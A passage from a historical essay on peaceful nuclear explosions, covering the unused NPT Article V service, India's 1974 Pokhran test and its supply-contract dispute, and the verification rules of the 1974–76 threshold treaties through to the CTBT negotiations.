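The United States rejected Brazil's interpretation. The Soviet Union delayed signing the treaty's protocol for nuclear-weapon states until 1978 because of the ambiguity, and when it ratified the protocol it declared that any peaceful nuclear explosion by a member would violate the treaty. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil agreed with each other to prohibit all nuclear explosive devices, reasoning that peaceful devices could not then be technically distinguished from military ones.

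### What the IAEA prepared

The IAEA prepared extensively to provide a peaceful nuclear explosion service, but no one ever used it. The agency held five technical meetings on peaceful explosions between 1970 and 1976. In 1974 its board approved procedures for handling early requests, and the agency set up a register of states that could supply explosives or advice. It opened a small unit for peaceful explosions in January 1975.

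The special agreement made less progress. At the 1975 review conference eight countries, including Mexico, Nigeria and Yugoslavia, asked the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to start consultations on it immediately. The three governments and their allies preferred to leave the matter to the IAEA. An advisory group of 41 states then met until August 1977 and set out four possible legal forms for the agreement, from a full multilateral treaty to a memorandum of understanding. Governments never concluded one in any of these forms.

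Two countries made serious enquiries. In 1971 Madagascar asked whether a nuclear explosion could remove a rock that obstructed a harbour project. France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all offered experts to study the idea, but it went no further. Egypt was interested in letting Mediterranean water flow through turbines into the Qattara Depression, a low-lying part of its western desert. A West German firm studied the use of nuclear explosives to dig a canal for the water, and an IAEA mission visited the site in spring 1976. Shaker reports that, up to 1977, this was the only case to which the agency had applied its procedures. By 1995 the agency had no requests for the service under consideration.

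### Was the promise broken?

A supplier would have broken the main promise only by refusing a practical service that a member had asked for. The enquiries from Egypt and Madagascar never reached that point, so it would be unfair to say that the nuclear-weapon states withheld the benefits. Members also had a clear right to negotiations on a special agreement "as soon as possible", yet the treaty's three sponsors were still resisting a conference five years after it entered into force. They arguably broke their obligation to negotiate, though an agreement would have had very little to regulate.

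Goldschmidt, who chaired the IAEA's board, called the clause "a dead letter" and peaceful explosions "the first civilian victim of the cause of non-proliferation". He points to the end of American civil tests in 1973, India's explosion in 1974 and the silence that followed years of publicity. This overstates the role of non-proliferation. Poor economics and public distrust were already ending Plowshare, whose budget had fallen to $13.7 million by 1970, the year the NPT entered into force. The promise became moot to some extent because the technology it depended on failed.

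The promise had also been rather empty from the start. The benefits were only "potential", and suppliers had no duty to deliver them. The most ambitious projects, canals and harbours, were mostly illegal under the LTBT's rule on radioactive debris. In December 1968, five months after the NPT opened for signature, an American cratering experiment called Schooner released radioactivity that sampling stations detected in Canada. The United States had acknowledged in its 1967 principles that such projects might need an amendment to the LTBT, but Article V does not require anyone to seek one.

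Peaceful nuclear explosions had some real uses, such as putting out burning gas wells, and by 1969 the Soviet Union was describing itself as a future supplier of explosion services. A treaty member with such a well might have gained something from Article V. But most non-nuclear states had no plans to build explosives of any kind, so they gave up little by joining and were hardly affected when the service never appeared. The bargain was worst for countries such as India and Brazil, which wanted to master the technology themselves. Cheap explosions carried out by foreigners would not have given them that mastery, and neither country joined the treaty when it opened.

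## India's 1974 test and the dispute over what it was

India never joined the NPT, so the treaty's ban on owning nuclear explosives did not bind it. But India was bound by older, vaguer promises to Canada and the United States, which had helped to equip its nuclear laboratories on condition that it used their help for peaceful purposes. Nobody had written down whether an explosion could be a peaceful purpose.

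### The argument over CIRUS

The equipment was CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor supplied by Canada and located at Trombay, near Bombay. In 1956 the United States agreed to supply the reactor's heavy water, which slows neutrons so that the reactor can run on natural uranium. Some of that uranium turns into plutonium, which a nearby chemical plant could extract. Cline (1972), the State Department's intelligence chief, estimated in *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test* that India might already have separated 50 to 60 kilograms of plutonium; the Nagasaki bomb had contained about six.

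India had promised to use the American heavy water only for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", and had made Canada a similar promise about the reactor. Neither agreement provided for inspection or mentioned explosions, which is not very surprising, since the arrangement began the year before Plowshare.

By 1970 the omission had become a problem. Vikram Sarabhai, who ran India's Department of Atomic Energy, was openly defending India's right to peaceful explosions. Pakistan feared an Indian test and was considering a United Nations resolution against states without nuclear weapons developing such explosives. That September, the State Department (1970) told its New Delhi embassy by telegram that the technology of peaceful explosives was "indistinguishable" from that of weapons, so developing one was "tantamount" to developing the other, and that using CIRUS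 plutonium in any nuclear explosive would break the contract. The AEC put this to India in a formal note on 16 November. India's atomic energy department never answered, according to *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of the Indian programme (Sarkar, 2022).

India's ambassador at the Geneva disarmament talks, V. C. Trivedi, had already accepted that weapons and peaceful devices used the same technology, but said that a weapon "has many characteristics which are not present in a peaceful device". India maintained that an underground peaceful explosion would not violate any of its commitments.

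The American argument was stronger as a description of the technology than as a reading of the contract. The United States was still setting off explosions that it called peaceful and had helped to write Article V, so it could hardly say that a peaceful explosion was a contradiction in terms. The State Department also argued that any other reading would conflict with American duties under the NPT and the Atomic Energy Act. This explains why American officials needed the narrow reading, but neither the treaty nor the act bound India. Still, India could not claim that it had misunderstood its supplier, because Seaborg had given Sarabhai the same reading in person in January 1967.

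Canada also objected, and at a higher level. The National Security Archive's annotated collection of declassified papers, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), includes an American report that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had "directly" warned the Indians not to use Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device.

American officials also tried to get other governments to accept that "peaceful", as used in IAEA agreements, ruled out explosive tests of every sort. *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (1972), a study by several US agencies of what to do about a possible Indian test, reports that India questioned this too. The memorandum also discusses offering India an explosion service like the one promised in Article V. It says that India would probably refuse if it had to give up building its own device, and that the offer might reduce the value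 of what NPT members had received for signing.

### The explosion at Pokhran

At 8.05 on the morning of 18 May 1974, Indian scientists set off a plutonium implosion device about 100 metres beneath the Thar desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. In such a device, conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core to start a runaway chain reaction. Sarkar describes the design as modelled on the Nagasaki bomb. The ground rose into a dome 34 metres high, then fell back and left a crater 47 metres in radius and 10 metres deep. India gave the yield as 12 kilotons, and later estimates range from 8 to 12.

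The plutonium for the test came from CIRUS, a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. India's ambassador in Washington, T. N. Kaul, nevertheless told the National Press Club that India had used only its own technology, material and personnel.

Two hours after the explosion, Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh called in David Schneider, the senior American diplomat in New Delhi while the ambassador was away. Schneider reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that Singh called the test a peaceful experiment to keep India abreast of a technology useful for mining and earth moving. Schneider replied that the United States did not believe it possible to distinguish peaceful explosions from military ones. Singh said that India had stayed out of the NPT because the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons. He added that India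 was absolutely opposed to military uses and could not afford them in any case.

In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a telegram sent the same day to his ambassador in London, Schneider (1974) considered whether India had deceived anyone. Indian officials had said that they were studying peaceful explosions, and a year earlier Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had mentioned research into their "ecological and geological aspects". Schneider concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." This was generous, since George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian programme, dates Gandhi's formal approval of the final preparations to September 1972, eight months before she spoke of studies. Local villagers also heard that the government was looking for oil while army engineers dug the shaft.

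The explosion broke no treaty. India belonged to the LTBT, but the explosion was underground, and Indian scientists reported that no radioactivity had escaped, a claim nobody outside India could check. In January 1975 Raja Ramanna, who directed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre at Trombay, and a colleague presented the measurements at an IAEA technical meeting on peaceful explosions.

### What the test settled

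When people call peaceful and military nuclear explosions indistinguishable, they may mean the devices, the events as an outsider sees them, the knowledge gained or the later use of the products. The Indian test provided fairly clear evidence about the device and the knowledge, but it did little to resolve whether an outsider could tell the events apart.

The device was in all important respects the core of a bomb, but it was still some way from a usable weapon. Brazil had made this point about civil explosives in the 1960s, and India's defence ministry made it in January 1975, arguing that the country had no tactical nuclear weapon and no means of delivering one. That argument could do little to reassure a neighbour, because India had already made the plutonium and got the explosive to work.

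India also learned that its design worked, which was useful whatever the test's purpose. Some foreign governments saw the value at once. In August 1974 the American ambassador, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported a conversation with Homi Sethna, then head of India's atomic energy department. Sethna told him that Egypt and Libya had both approached India for technology to make nuclear weapons, and that India would not provide it. Sethna had a motive to tell this story, because he wanted the Americans to see India as a responsible supplier, but he would have been unlikely to invent it if the technology had only civil uses.

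It is harder to say whether an outside observer could have identified the explosion's purpose, because India allowed no foreign monitoring. Distant seismometers could measure the size of the shock but not the reason for it. Better access might not have helped much. India's declared purpose was to study explosions, and a weapons designer also sets off a device to study it. If India had claimed to be digging a reservoir, an inspector could at least have checked for one. The same difficulty affected more than half of the Plowshare tests, which were experiments on the explosives themselves. It would have been less serious for a Soviet explosion that put out a burning gas well. The Indian case is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot verify the purpose of a development test, but weaker evidence about working civil projects.

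The explosion left only a crater, so later use of what it produced was hardly an issue. India could still put its remaining plutonium into weapons, but it had that plutonium before the test.

### What was new in 1974

Governments knew before India's 1974 test that a peaceful explosion was a bomb test under another name, though the discovery is commonly dated to that year. Adrian Fisher made the argument in Geneva in 1966, Seaborg repeated it to Sarabhai in 1967, and it became part of Article II of the NPT in 1968. In February 1972, Cline predicted that India would call any test peaceful and pointed out that the CIRUS agreements did not specifically forbid this. The test showed what could happen when governments believed that peaceful and military explosives were the same technology but left "peaceful explosion" available as a legal category.

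The label gave India a tenable reading of its contracts and gave friendly governments a reason not to punish the test. In *National Security Study Memorandum 156*, American agencies had doubted that other countries would join in sweeping penalties if India called the explosion peaceful. Yugoslavia's President Tito endorsed India's description, then sent a delegation to discuss nuclear cooperation. In June 1974 the countries that coordinated aid to India pledged $1.4 billion, $200 million more than the year before, mainly because of the oil crisis.

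India's rivals paid less attention to the "peaceful" label. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told his parliament that India was "brandishing the nuclear sword" to extract concessions. He had started a nuclear weapons programme in 1972, so the test reinforced that decision but did not cause it.

The United States could have pressed harder to close the gap before 1974, though India would probably not have agreed to new terms for a reactor that was already running. The National Security Archive describes nuclear proliferation as a low priority for President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his chief foreign-policy adviser, and the agencies' study of the Indian problem sat on Kissinger's desk. The United States also still had Plowshare, whose last explosion was on 17 May 1973, a year and a day before Pokhran. India's leaders concluded that they could hold peaceful explosions if the superpowers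 could.

Kissinger then weakened the American argument. After the test, he told Singh and Kaul that there was an "intellectual distinction" between an advanced country, which could precisely control the nature of a peaceful explosion, and a country at an early stage, which could not. Sarkar points out that this contradicts the earlier position that no one could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one. Kissinger's distinction was between states, and it would have permitted the American tests while ruling out the Indian one.

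### Why India did it

Historians still disagree about the motive. The most popular early explanation, which Moynihan made famous, was that Gandhi wanted to distract voters from rising prices, huge opposition rallies and a national railway strike that had begun ten days before the explosion.

The timing of the decision is evidence against this. Perkovich conjectures that support in principle had solidified by late 1971 and that work on the main components began in spring 1972. Gandhi was then at the height of her power, after India's victory over Pakistan and her party's success in state elections. The scientists originally planned to test in February 1974 but had to postpone, partly because the engineers hit water and needed a new shaft. Gandhi may well have welcomed the effect on public opinion, but she could not have planned the test as a response to the strike, because the strike had not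 yet begun.

Other historians see the test as a step towards weapons. A group at Trombay had been working on explosions since November 1964, the month after China's first nuclear test. Sarkar argues that India's leaders chose technologies with both civil and military uses because they wanted freedom of action. She notes that Indian scientists had talked to Americans in the 1960s about crude deterrents such as nuclear mines in the Himalayan passes, which would have needed no missiles. She also connects the test with India's absorption of Sikkim, a small kingdom on the Chinese border. The two happened in the same period, but her evidence that Gandhi coordinated them is mostly circumstantial.

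*The Imagined Arsenal* (Joshi, 2015), a study of the papers of two of Gandhi's closest advisers, provides the best archival evidence against an immediate weapons purpose. A high-level defence committee concluded in May 1973 that India could rule out a Chinese nuclear attack. The military chiefs did not mention the explosion in the new threat assessment they prepared just after it, in May and June 1974. Joshi found no ballistic missile in the defence plans before mid-1976, and the air force wanted new strike aircraft for conventional bombing.

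He also found that the finance and defence ministries disagreed over what India had done. In December 1974 the finance ministry claimed that Pakistan would now have to consider that India might drop a small nuclear weapon on a Pakistani target. The defence ministry replied that India's policy was peaceful, that it had no such weapon, and that the "nuclear blast" played no part in its defence planning. Both ministries had budgetary motives, because inflation had eroded the defence budget and the finance ministry wanted a reason to cut conventional forces, which the defence ministry wanted to keep. Even so, it is hard to believe that two of the most important ministries would have disagreed so fundamentally if Gandhi had told them that she was building a deterrent.

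Joshi acknowledges that this evidence is limited. Gandhi kept nuclear decisions to a very small circle, and no record of her thinking is available. The ministries were planning only a few years ahead, so she could have had a long-term worry about China that their files don't record. A first test is useful to a country that may want weapons in ten years, even if it has no bomber ready. The National Security Archive commentary dates India's basic decision to produce nuclear weapons to the 1980s.

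The remaining explanation is the official one, that the test was a scientific experiment for civil ends. The scientists certainly pushed for the test, and Sarabhai's death at the end of 1971 removed a chief who had preferred to spend money on space. But there was little civil demand for nuclear explosions. In August 1974, when members of parliament asked whether the state oil commission was looking into them, the minister replied that it was studying published literature and that the technique was still experimental. India exploded no more nuclear devices until May 1998, when it openly tested weapons.

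Ramanna, who led the work, told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, in 1997 that the device had been a bomb and the test "not all that peaceful". He said that a gun is a gun whether one shoots at a person or at the ground. His testimony is strong, but it is mostly about the device, and the American government had made the same point since 1966. Trivedi had also partly conceded it. Ramanna's remarks are less useful as evidence of what Gandhi intended, and he made them when many Indians were proud of the bomb.

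Most of the evidence fits the explanation that Gandhi wanted to show that India could set off a nuclear explosion and had not decided what to do next. If so, even an inspector with access to every government file might not have been able to say whether the test was civil or military. A rule that depends on purpose works badly when the actor wants to keep both options open.

### New terms of supply

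Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation immediately. The two governments negotiated for a year over the unfinished power reactors in Rajasthan, and their officials initialled an agreement in March 1976. Two months later, Canada ended the cooperation for good. India's foreign secretary, Jagat Mehta, complained of a breach of faith. He wrote that peaceful explosions were an internationally recognised concept and that India did not accept Canada's view that a peaceful explosion was no different from a bomb. He also blamed Canadian domestic politics, with some reason, since the Canadian press disliked nuclear exports to authoritarian governments and Gandhi had suspended civil liberties in 1975.

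The wider response was the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Within weeks of the test the Nixon administration decided to consult the other main exporters of nuclear technology, and seven of them met in London in 1975. An earlier committee had been working out which exports needed inspection under the NPT. The new group was open to suppliers outside the treaty, so France could take part. Other developments also prompted its creation. The oil crisis had created many new customers for reactors, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, both of which could supply a weapons programme.

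The group's guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, closed the gap in the CIRUS agreements. Under them, a supplier should export listed items only if the buyer's government formally promises not to use them for "any nuclear explosive device". A buyer who sets off such a device with the supplier's material has broken the promise, even if it says the explosion was meant to dig a canal or extract gas. The rules for the rest of civil nuclear trade still depend on purpose, since the buyer may use the same material to generate electricity.

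Better wording alone would not have prevented the 1974 test. Cline had noted that without inspections the agreements could not stop India from using CIRUS plutonium in secret experiments. Clearer wording would have put India openly in breach once it announced the explosion, which might have made the decision harder, but only inspection could have given warning. Suppliers therefore tightened both the wording and the inspections. A 1978 US law required buyers of nuclear exports to accept international inspection of all their nuclear plants. India refused, and in 1980 President Carter overrode the law to send it two shipments of reactor fuel, because he wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

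India's response to the new terms depended on how badly it needed the goods. It refused to promise France that it would keep French material out of future explosions. But by the summer of 1976 its American supply of heavy water was in doubt, and it turned to the Soviet Union for 200 tons. The Soviet government asked for IAEA inspection and a written statement that India would not use the resulting nuclear material for weapons "or any other nuclear explosive mechanism". The heavy water began to arrive in December, so India presumably gave the statement. The two countries had signed the contract on 11 June, two weeks after the Soviet Union signed the PNET. The Soviet Union continued its own peaceful explosions for another twelve years.

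## Attempts to permit peaceful explosions under limits and inspection

For more than twenty years before the 1996 ban, the United States and the Soviet Union looked for rules that would allow peaceful explosions without helping each other's weapons programmes. They first considered looking inside the explosives and later settled for limiting their yield. By 1980 they had provisionally agreed to stop the explosions for a few years.

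### Looking inside the device

On 31 October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, opened talks in Geneva on ending nuclear tests. Plowshare, the American programme for peaceful nuclear explosions, was about a year old. *Nuclear Test Bans*, the US National Academies' history, reports that the US government had not agreed internally on how to handle peaceful explosions. The Atomic Energy Commission and influential members of Congress expected great economic benefits from Plowshare, but officials also recognised that it could not continue under a comprehensive ban.

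The negotiators tried to get around the problem by allowing a peaceful explosion if the other side could first inspect the device's internal design and confirm that it was not a weapon under development. A state learns little about weapons from exploding a design it has already tested, so an inspector who found only an old design could safely approve the project. But the inspector would also see how the other side built its nuclear explosives. And civil engineers wanted new designs that used less fission and produced less fallout, so an inspector would have found the very kind of development work that the rule was supposed to prevent.

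Plowshare's supporters realised that neither government was likely to open its devices to inspection, so requiring this would in practice end the programme. They proposed giving each side a quota of peaceful explosions instead. A quota required no inspection of the devices, but it would also let each side run that many weapons tests and call them peaceful. Officials saw that this contradicted the aim of a comprehensive ban.

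The talks failed mainly over how many suspicious tremors each side could inspect on the other's territory, so the three governments never had to choose between a comprehensive ban and peaceful explosions.

### "Any other nuclear explosion"

In July 1963 the three governments gave up on a comprehensive ban and negotiated the LTBT in Moscow in ten days. The American draft would have allowed peaceful explosions in the atmosphere if the parties approved them unanimously, but the Soviet delegation objected. According to the National Academies, the Americans dropped the exception once the Soviets had accepted an explicit right to withdraw from the treaty and a procedure for amending it by a majority that included all three original parties.

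The United States probably gave up very little. Under the unanimity rule, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any American canal, just as it could veto an amendment. The amendment procedure at least let Plowshare's supporters raise the matter again, and both governments wanted a quick agreement.

Article I of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. In *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the UN disarmament research institute's guide for diplomats, Schmalberger (1991) interprets "any other nuclear explosion" as covering peaceful explosions. The treaty's title mentions only weapons tests, so the ban on nuclear excavation in the open air depends on that wording. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* of 1996 repeats it, also in Article I.

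The LTBT allowed both weapons tests and peaceful explosions underground, provided the debris stayed within the country. A state therefore gained no legal advantage by calling a weapons test peaceful. That changed in 1974, when the superpowers agreed to limit underground weapons tests in a treaty that did not cover peaceful explosions.

### A cap for weapons tests only

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) in Moscow on 3 July 1974, less than seven weeks after India's nuclear explosion. Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the two teams wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left the maximum yield blank for the leaders to fill in.

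The Soviet ministries had wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kt, and more at lower yields. The Americans refused to discuss it, and the Soviet diplomats saw that policing it would require stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. An American official, William Hyland, later told Timerbaev how the final limit was set. The American military had asked for 600 kt. Henry Kissinger thought this too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, but then had second thoughts. At the summit Nixon proposed 150, and Brezhnev accepted it over Gromyko's protests. Timerbaev was not in the room but thinks the story is fairly reliable. If it is, the limit came from bargaining rather than from any difference between weapons and civil explosives at 150 kt.

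The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's cap on the size of weapon tests barely constrained either side, because both had by then largely finished developing their most powerful warheads. Article III of the treaty (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists) excludes peaceful explosions and leaves them to a later agreement. The Soviet programme of peaceful explosions was still growing, and Moscow was considering using them to dig canals that would divert its northern rivers.

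This left an obvious loophole, because a state that could no longer test a 300-kt warhead at its test site could still test it as part of a canal project. Negotiators had too little time to close the loophole before the summit, so the United States held the TTBT back from the Senate until July 1976, when the companion treaty was ready.

### The terms of the 1976 treaty

Negotiating the companion treaty, the PNET, took 18 months. Timerbaev admits that the talks were really about limits on Soviet explosions, since the Americans had already wound down their programme. He thought this fair, because a state could pass off tests of improved weapons as peaceful explosions. Brezhnev and Gerald Ford signed the treaty on 28 May 1976.

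The central rule of the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty is that no individual peaceful explosion may exceed 150 kt, the same cap that applies to weapons tests. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a secret briefing for allies on the finished text, the two sides had tried hard to find a way to allow larger civil charges without providing military benefits that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty ruled out, but had not found one. The treaty left the question of larger charges for later.

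The negotiators then agreed that an explosion's location would determine which treaty applied. Any explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and the PNET governed all others. Timerbaev calls this rule a "formality". He writes that it had proved practically impossible to tell the two activities apart, and that the rule did not stop a state from disguising a weapons test as a peaceful explosion.

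The text still restricted explosions by purpose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *PNE Treaty* (1976) bans "any explosion which does not carry out a peaceful application". An agreed statement adds that development testing of nuclear explosives is not a peaceful application, even if the explosives are for civil use. Such tests had to take place at the weapons sites. The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, but by its standard India's 1974 explosion would probably have counted as a weapons test, since its declared aim was to study explosions, and so would the 15 Plowshare experiments on devices.

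The state carrying out an explosion had to give the other side more information as the planned yield rose and, at higher yields, more access. The table summarises the original protocol, as given by NTI and in FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*.

| Planned total yield | What the other side received |
|---|---|
| Any | Purpose, place, date, yield and type of rock, with first notice at least 90 days before crews began placing the explosives |
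| Above 50 kt | Also the number of charges, and the yield, position, depth and timing of each |
| Above 75 kt | Also a detailed description of the geology |
| Above 100 kt | Also a site plan and details of the facilities, with first notice at 180 days; observers if both sides thought them useful |
| Above 150 kt (groups only) | Observers by right, who could measure the yield of every charge |
| Above 500 kt (groups only) | Also the right to set up a temporary network of seismometers |

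In an emergency, such as a burning gas well, a state could give as little as 30 days' notice before placing the explosive, if the yield did not exceed 100 kt.

Observers could examine rock samples, watch crews lower the explosives and seal the hole, and check that the buildings and equipment on the site fitted the stated purpose. They were not allowed to see the device or seek information about its design. Under the 1976 rules, inspectors measured the size of the explosion, whereas the proposal from around 1960 would have had them look inside the device to find out what it was for.

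The host also worried that the observers' instruments might be spying equipment. The protocol therefore required observers who brought their own instruments to deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose which set the observers would use and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion. When observers wanted a photograph, the host's staff took it with an instant camera supplied by the observers, and each side received a copy.

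### Ten charges for a canal

Digging a canal means firing a row of charges almost together, and the treaty has special rules for group explosions. Charges belong to one group if they go off no more than five seconds apart and their positions can be linked by straight lines, each at most 40 kilometres long. A group may not exceed 1,500 kt in total, and each charge in it is still limited to 150 kt.

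Suppose Soviet engineers planned to fire ten charges of 150 kt each. The total of 1,500 kt would be exactly the maximum allowed. The protocol's formula would require the depth of each charge in metres to be at least 30 times the 3.4th root of its yield in kilotons, or about 131 metres. The project would be formally legal if the debris also stayed inside the Soviet Union.

An American seismometer thousands of kilometres away would record the ten shocks on top of one another. It could give some idea of the total, but two very different projects could have the same total:

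10 × 150 kt = 1,500 kt

(9 × 100 kt) + (1 × 600 kt) = 1,500 kt

The second project includes a charge four times the cap, as large as the tests that the American military had wanted to keep in 1974. A cap on individual explosions would therefore do little to limit canal projects unless the verifiers could measure each charge separately. The protocol gave them the right to do this, using electrical sensors close to the charges, for any group with a combined yield above 150 kt. In the method Schmalberger describes, technicians run a cable down the hole that holds the device or a nearby one. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens reveals the yield.

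The verifiers also needed to know whether there was an undeclared eleventh charge. In a project of this size they could set up five more seismic stations than there were charges, so 15 here. The stations would stand within 15 kilometres of the points above the charges. They would start operating at least 20 days before crews began placing the explosives and could continue for up to three days after the explosion. The protocol also allowed no more than five charges of 50 kt or less in any group above 500 kt, probably because small shocks are the hardest to pick out among large ones.

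The U.S. Department of State called the agreement to admit observers a breakthrough, because the Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site observation on its territory. But the provision applied mainly to canals, and the Soviets never built one with nuclear explosives. Most of their peaceful explosions were small, and the treaty did not provide for observers below 100 kt.

Even checking a yield from a distance was difficult. According to a Soviet document cited by Timerbaev, the United States sent 13 inquiries between 1976 and 1985 about Soviet explosions that seemed to exceed 150 kt, and the Soviet Union sent eight in return. Much of the difficulty came from geology. The hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, carries shocks better than the ground in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same yield. Peaceful explosions were even harder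 to measure because they took place all over the Soviet Union, in rock where nobody had calibrated the signals.

These doubts helped delay ratification until the two governments agreed on new protocols in June 1990. Verifiers could now inspect the site of a peaceful explosion above 35 kt or, if it was above 50 kt, measure its yield directly instead. The new protocol on peaceful explosions, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*, also tightened the rules for canals. A group of charges could exceed 150 kt in total only if both sides first agreed on specific procedures for measuring each one, so the ten-charge canal was no longer automatically allowed. The treaties entered into force that December, two years after the last peaceful explosion.

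### Taking away the advantage

Unlike the earlier proposals, the PNET was meant to ensure that a state would gain nothing by falsely claiming that an explosion was peaceful. Its negotiators had given up on proving whether such claims were true. The treaty therefore had to set the same yield cap for peaceful explosions as for weapons tests. If the cap for peaceful explosions had been higher, a state could have tested larger weapons by calling the tests peaceful.

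The approach worked fairly well, at least on paper, for two states with mature arsenals, because labelling an explosion peaceful was mostly a burden. In 1980 the Soviet Union could have disguised a 100-kt weapons test as a gas project, but it could also have tested the same device legally at Semipalatinsk, with better instruments and without sending Washington a description three months beforehand. The TTBT committed both states to keep tests to a minimum but set no quota that disguised tests could evade. The agreed statement also barred weapons-test instruments from civil sites, which reduced what either state could learn from a disguised test.

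This success was modest. The treaties closed a loophole in a generous cap, and Schmalberger finds that they put no serious constraint on weapons development. The approach also depended on weapons tests being legal, since a state had no reason to disguise a test that it was allowed to conduct elsewhere.

When a state tests its first nuclear device, the main military benefit is knowing that the device works, which the state can learn at almost any yield. India's device yielded about 12 kt at most, so a 150-kt cap would not have affected it, and inspectors who confirmed the yield would only have confirmed that India had a working bomb. The cap might not stop a state's first hydrogen bomb either, since Schmalberger puts the likely yield of a first test above 10 kt. He also reports that the Soviet government officially described its first nuclear explosion, in 1949, as an exploration of peaceful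 uses.

A non-nuclear member of the NPT may not make any nuclear weapons, so an equal limit on civil nuclear explosives would ban those too. Article II of the treaty already does this. India had not joined, so neither ban applied to it.

Some supporters of a comprehensive test ban argued that the PNET damaged the NPT by giving peaceful explosions a formal place in a treaty, which encouraged interest in them. This argument has some merit. India's complaint to Canada in 1976, that the world recognised peaceful explosions, was harder to dismiss when the two largest nuclear powers had just written a treaty about them.

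### The moratorium proposed in 1977–1980

The same reasoning created a problem for the superpowers themselves once they returned to a comprehensive ban. If the limit on weapons tests fell from 150 kt to zero, even the smallest peaceful explosion would again offer a military advantage. They had to either ban peaceful explosions too or find a way to make them useless to weapons designers.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began formal talks in October 1977. They drafted a treaty to prohibit weapons tests in every environment, with a separate protocol for peaceful explosions. According to the National Academies, the protocol set a moratorium on all peaceful explosions for as long as the treaty lasted, unless the parties agreed on a way to prevent anyone from gaining military information from the explosions.

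That condition concerned what a state might learn, whatever it intended. A Soviet project genuinely meant to dig a canal could still fail it, because the engineers would see how their explosives performed while American weapons designers could test nothing. No one had found a way to meet such a condition in twenty years of trying, so the moratorium was close to a ban in practice.

A temporary ban was easier for Moscow to accept than a permanent one because the treaty was reportedly to last only three years, after which the parties would have had to discuss peaceful explosions again. The short term also suited the American military, which worried about how reliable its warheads would be after a long period without tests. But both governments were putting off the decision. The Soviet Union could have kept its teams and plans together for three years and then asked to resume the explosions.

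The talks failed for other reasons. The American weapons laboratories opposed any comprehensive ban, and President Carter put off hard decisions on it to avoid endangering a separate treaty on long-range missiles. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the prospects for both treaties collapsed. The negotiators adjourned after Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980 and did not return.

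In 1982 the Soviet Union presented the United Nations with a treaty outline based largely on the joint draft, again with a moratorium on peaceful explosions for as long as the treaty lasted. This time the treaty would have no end date once all five permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it, so the moratorium could have lasted indefinitely. The Soviet Union continued its own peaceful explosions for another six years. The idea of postponing a decision on whether to allow them came up again in the final negotiations of 1996.

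## How the test-ban treaty of 1996 came to cover peaceful explosions

Negotiations on the CTBT opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a permanent forum that then had 38 members. The conference worked by consensus, so any member could hold up the treaty, including China, the only one that fought openly to the end for peaceful explosions.

Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) gives by far the most detailed account of the argument. She had coordinated Greenpeace's campaign against nuclear tests before reporting on the talks from Geneva for a group of British disarmament organisations. She also helped defeat one of the compromises on peaceful explosions, so her verdict on how much campaigners achieved warrants some caution.

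### The exceptions that states wanted

At first, each of the five nuclear-weapon states wanted the ban to exempt some explosions. France and Britain asked for the right to test the safety of their warheads in "exceptional circumstances". China proposed to forbid any weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy". This wording would have banned even the tiny tests that the Americans favoured and that China feared it lacked the technology to conduct. It would also have allowed civil explosions, because it mentioned only weapon tests.

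All the non-nuclear states opposed an exception for safety tests, and Pakistan argued that states could exploit one. Nobody could verify that a state was not using its safety tests to improve its weapons. Johnson reports that China appeared to share this worry, although the same objection applied to peaceful explosions. France and Britain withdrew their request for the exception on 6 April 1995.

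By then Australia had proposed the wording that became the treaty's central rule. Each party would undertake not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", a phrase the LTBT had applied to three environments in 1963. Australia's paper is dated 9 March 1995. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report from Johnson's organisation, says that in a debate the same day China defended peaceful explosions by citing Article V of the NPT. China argued that they were a peaceful use of nuclear energy, and that the nuclear-weapon states ought to provide the benefits to everyone else.

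### The NPT conference of 1995

China repeated the argument in New York that spring, when the members of the NPT met to review the treaty and decide whether to extend it beyond its first 25 years. China's opening statement cited Article V and the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV.

Australia replied with a working paper for the conference to adopt. The paper noted that no state had an active programme of peaceful explosions, that the IAEA had received no request for the service, and that nobody had demonstrated the potential benefits. It also noted serious concerns about the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons. It said that banning all nuclear explosions would not harm the peaceful use of nuclear energy, a point meant for governments that wanted reactors and feared that an attack on Article V might also weaken Article IV.

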